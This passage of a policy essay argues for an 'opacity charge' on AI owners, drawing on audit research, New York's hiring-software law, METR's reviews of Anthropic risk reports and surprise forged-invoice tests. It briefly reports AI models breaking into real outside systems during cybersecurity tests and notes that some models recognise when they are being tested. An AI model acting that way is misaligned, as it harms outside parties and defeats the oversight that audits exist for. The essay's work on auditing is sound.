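A high charge for opacity gets companies to disclose something, but they will choose whatever lowers the charge most cheaply. The danger, as Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), is that people neglect their other tasks when only one is rewarded.

Suppose the closed payment company has 1,000 spare hours of engineering time. An hour spent fixing the agent saves the company $150 in losses and its clients and suppliers $300. An hour spent writing safety documents prevents no losses. Without an opacity charge, the engineers fix the agent. If each hour of writing takes $200 off the charge, the company gains $50,000 more from 1,000 hours of writing than it would from repairs, while its clients and suppliers lose the $300,000 that repairs would have saved them.

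A larger charge would not help. If the discount were only $100 an hour, the engineers would go back to fixing the agent. Holmström and Milgrom conclude more generally that weak incentives can be better than strong ones when nobody can measure an important part of the job. A large opacity charge therefore requires a better measure of openness than a small one does. Banks' default estimates similarly became less reliable once capital requirements depended on them.

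American civil rights law banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how many employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These were visible signs of compliance that an employer could adopt without changing much about whom it hired or promoted. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that corporate ethics codes and training deterred misconduct, although courts and regulators were lenient toward companies that had them.

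Compliance can become a formality even in industries where mistakes are deadly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster that found formal compliance procedures had let managers overlook uncomfortable facts about safety.

### A law that produced 18 audit reports

New York City has already tried compulsory disclosure for one kind of AI. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor compare how often the software selects men and women and members of different racial groups. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the software.

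In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply. They called this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that has nothing to report from one that is hiding a bad result.

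This is Dye's problem in practice, and the law gives employers with bad results a reason to exploit it. The law doesn't forbid software that favors one group, but a published audit showing a large gap could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to decide that the law doesn't apply.

Weak enforcement also let companies stay silent with little risk. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Owners therefore shouldn't decide whether an opacity charge applies to them. A regulator could charge every company that lets software approve payments, and reduce the charge only for those that prove they should pay less.

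### A score for disclosure

A regulator might use the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team of researchers, as a ready-made measure. It scores developers of large AI models out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some questions and added several companies, so the fall doesn't show that each developer became that much more secretive.

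If the regulator multiplied a $450,000 charge by the share of points a developer had missed, IBM would pay $22,500 and xAI $387,000. The difference would reflect real differences in openness, but the index scores what developers disclose, not how their models behave. A developer could earn one point by publishing that its model often accepts forged invoices as genuine, and another by publishing how much energy it used in training. The energy figure is useful, but it has no bearing on how the model handles invoices. The cheapest way to cut the charge would be to earn the easiest points first.

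The index still shows which developers have made statements that someone could check, and a regulator could use it to decide where to send auditors.

### What outsiders learn when they see more

Public documents can mislead even when every sentence in them is true, because the developer chooses what to leave out. Outsiders rarely see the omitted material, but Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read fuller versions of its public risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its claim that models automating research posed very little catastrophic risk.

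In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

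An insurer that had set its price from the public report would therefore have given Anthropic too much credit for its monitoring. But if the insurer raised Anthropic's price because of the review and charged the ordinary rate to a rival that showed METR nothing, developers would learn to keep reviewers out. To prevent this, insurers have to charge developers more for disclosing nothing than for receiving a mediocre review.

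The October review was also fairly limited, because Jurkovic and her colleagues at METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They were still judging a document, though a more complete one. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact the review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto right weakens the evidence from published reviews in general, because outsiders never see the reviews that a developer blocks.

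METR got much more information for its next assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers between August 12 and October 29. The public version of the August report had said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the best estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

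In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader of the public version of the Risk Report would probably have thought they were well below it. A regulator that raised a developer's charge at such a threshold would need the private estimate.

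The public still can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate reason but one outsiders cannot test. However, METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This deals with Dye's problem, because readers know the evidence exists and an independent group has seen it.

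An opacity charge could build on this arrangement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the developer's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The regulator could then base the charge on evidence that the developer's rivals do not see.

Preparing for inspection can also reveal problems the developer had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts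 and found no others as serious.

This is one case, and nobody charged Anthropic for opacity, so it isn't evidence that a charge would have the same effect. But it suggests that requesting raw records can uncover problems that requesting a report would not, since Anthropic could have written an honest report in July and still left out the fourth incident.

### Polluting factories and the auditors they hired

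The best evidence on how to get honest audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to submit an audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

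Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. They worked with the state regulator to randomly divide 473 plants into two similar-sized groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, paid from a central fund. The fee was about $900, nearly twice the average that plants in the first group reported paying. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

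The table compares the two groups late in the second year. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, and "dust" means suspended particles from the plants' boilers.

| | Plant pays its auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

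Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass without looking suspicious. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the second row shows it didn't end them.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the central fund was paying, so the auditors themselves were not the main problem. For AI, this suggests that training or certifying better auditors would achieve less than changing who hires them.

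About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Those plants had good reason to improve, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and sometimes cut off their water or electricity. Honest audits would have changed much less without such consequences. An opacity charge would be a milder consequence.

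Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If the fee were too low, an auditor would have to skip the measurements. Non-randomized evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy also helped.

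About 30% of the plants in the reformed group still submitted no audit, much the same as in the other group. Some had closed or claimed exemption, but others risked a penalty. Better auditors don't help when owners refuse to be audited, so an AI rule would need both honest audits and a high charge for going unaudited.

Factories are also easier to audit than AI systems. There is an agreed way to measure dust and a legal limit on it, whereas some AI models can recognize when they are being tested. Random assignment also requires many auditors, and 42 firms were auditing the Gujarat plants in the first year. Very few organizations could now examine the most advanced AI models as METR did, and choosing at random among three auditors would not keep them independent of the companies they audit for long. For ordinary payment agents, many accounting and security firms could probably learn to do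 the work.

### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

Bond issuers also choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of this arrangement. In the first, Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of complex securities backed by pools of debt. The team that monitored the ratings afterwards was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had the knowledge to rate the securities better than it did.

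In the second study, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the issuers and the other by the investors who used the ratings. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

Letting investors pay for ratings creates a different problem, because a rating is hard to keep secret and most investors would wait for someone else to buy it. A central fund avoids both problems if every AI owner has to contribute. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to urgently explore new ways of paying auditors and to adopt standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. AI insurance has started with the older model, since a vendor seeking AIUC-1 certification picks its own auditor.

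### Designing a charge that is hard to satisfy with paper

The simplest rule is to base the charge on the results of unannounced tests. An inspector could slip 300 forged invoices into the closed company's ordinary mail over a year. If the agent paid none of them, the rule for clean records would put its failure rate on such forgeries below 1 in 100. If it paid six, the best estimate would be 2 in 100, and the charge would rise. The company could know how many forgeries to expect, as the Gujarat auditors knew that engineers would repeat 20% of their readings, but not which invoices were forged. The forgeries would have to look real to the agent as well as to the staff, or the test would measure only how well the agent behaves when it suspects a test.

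A discount should also depend on whether the evidence could have turned out badly. Suppose half of all agents are safe, with expected losses of $50,000 a year, and half are unsafe, with expected losses of $500,000. An insurer that knows nothing else would charge $275,000. It can review the owner's safety documents or run a surprise test. Safe agents pass either check 95% of the time, but unsafe ones pass the document review 90% of the time and the surprise test only 20% of the time. The chance that an agent is safe after it passes a check is

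*share of safe agents that pass / (share of safe agents that pass + share of unsafe agents that pass)*,

because the two kinds are equally common. For the surprise test, this is 0.95/1.15, or 83%.

| Check | Chance that an agent is safe if it passes | Price after a pass | Price after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | 51% | $269,000 | $350,000 |
| Surprise test | 83% | $128,000 | $474,000 |

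Passing the document review is worth a discount of $6,000, and passing the surprise test is worth $147,000. The second discount is larger because an unsafe agent would probably have failed the surprise test. By the same reasoning, an insurer should give a company much more credit for letting an auditor choose any week's logs than for handing over a week the company picked, even if both sets of logs turn out equally clean.

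False statements need a penalty large enough to outweigh the chance of getting away with them. Suppose a company could avoid a $450,000 yearly fee by lying about its tests, and an inspector would catch the lie 20% of the time. The company would gain $450,000 with a probability of 80% and forfeit *F* with a probability of 20%, so lying would not pay if

*0.2F > 0.8 × $450,000*,

which means that *F* must be more than $1.8 million. If inspectors caught only 5% of lies, it would have to be more than $8.55 million. A small company might not have the money, so it would have to post it in advance, as with a liability bond.

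A company that fears forfeiting $1.8 million over an honest mistake will write as vaguely as it can. The forfeit should therefore apply only to specific statements that the company could easily have checked, such as a claim that an employee releases every payment above $10,000. Companies should also be able to correct a statement without penalty before an inspector arrives. Vague statements would earn no discount, so companies would have little reason to make them.

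### What documents are still good for

Records are still valuable, largely because they can show a court or an investigator after an accident what a company knew and what it did about it. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can already matter in American negligence cases. A company that documents how it followed such a standard has evidence that it took reasonable care.

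But following common practice is not always a defense. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which tugboats lost their cargo because they had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, yet the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. An AI company that recorded that it had considered a cheap safeguard, and why it rejected it, would give a future court similar evidence, which might be used against the company.

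That possibility makes the record informative, but it may also discourage honest record-keeping. If a frank memo about a weakness could lose the company a lawsuit and the lack of one could not, its lawyers would prefer that nobody write it. Europe's new product liability rules create the opposite incentive, since a court presumes that a product was defective when its manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

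Records also help prevent future accidents. If the closed company's agent pays a forged invoice, detailed logs may show whether the forgery fooled the model or an employee had switched off a check the week before. Other companies using the same model would need to know which happened. Aviation regulators rely on this kind of record. Kierans and colleagues point out that aircraft software must have documentation that lets an inspector trace it throughout its life.

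An opacity charge could treat such records as a minimum requirement. A company without them would pay more, as a bank does when its loss data fall short of the Basel Committee's standards. But having them would earn a discount only after someone had checked them against the actions of the company's agent. To guard against anyone altering the records after an accident, the company could deposit a copy of each day's logs with a third party.
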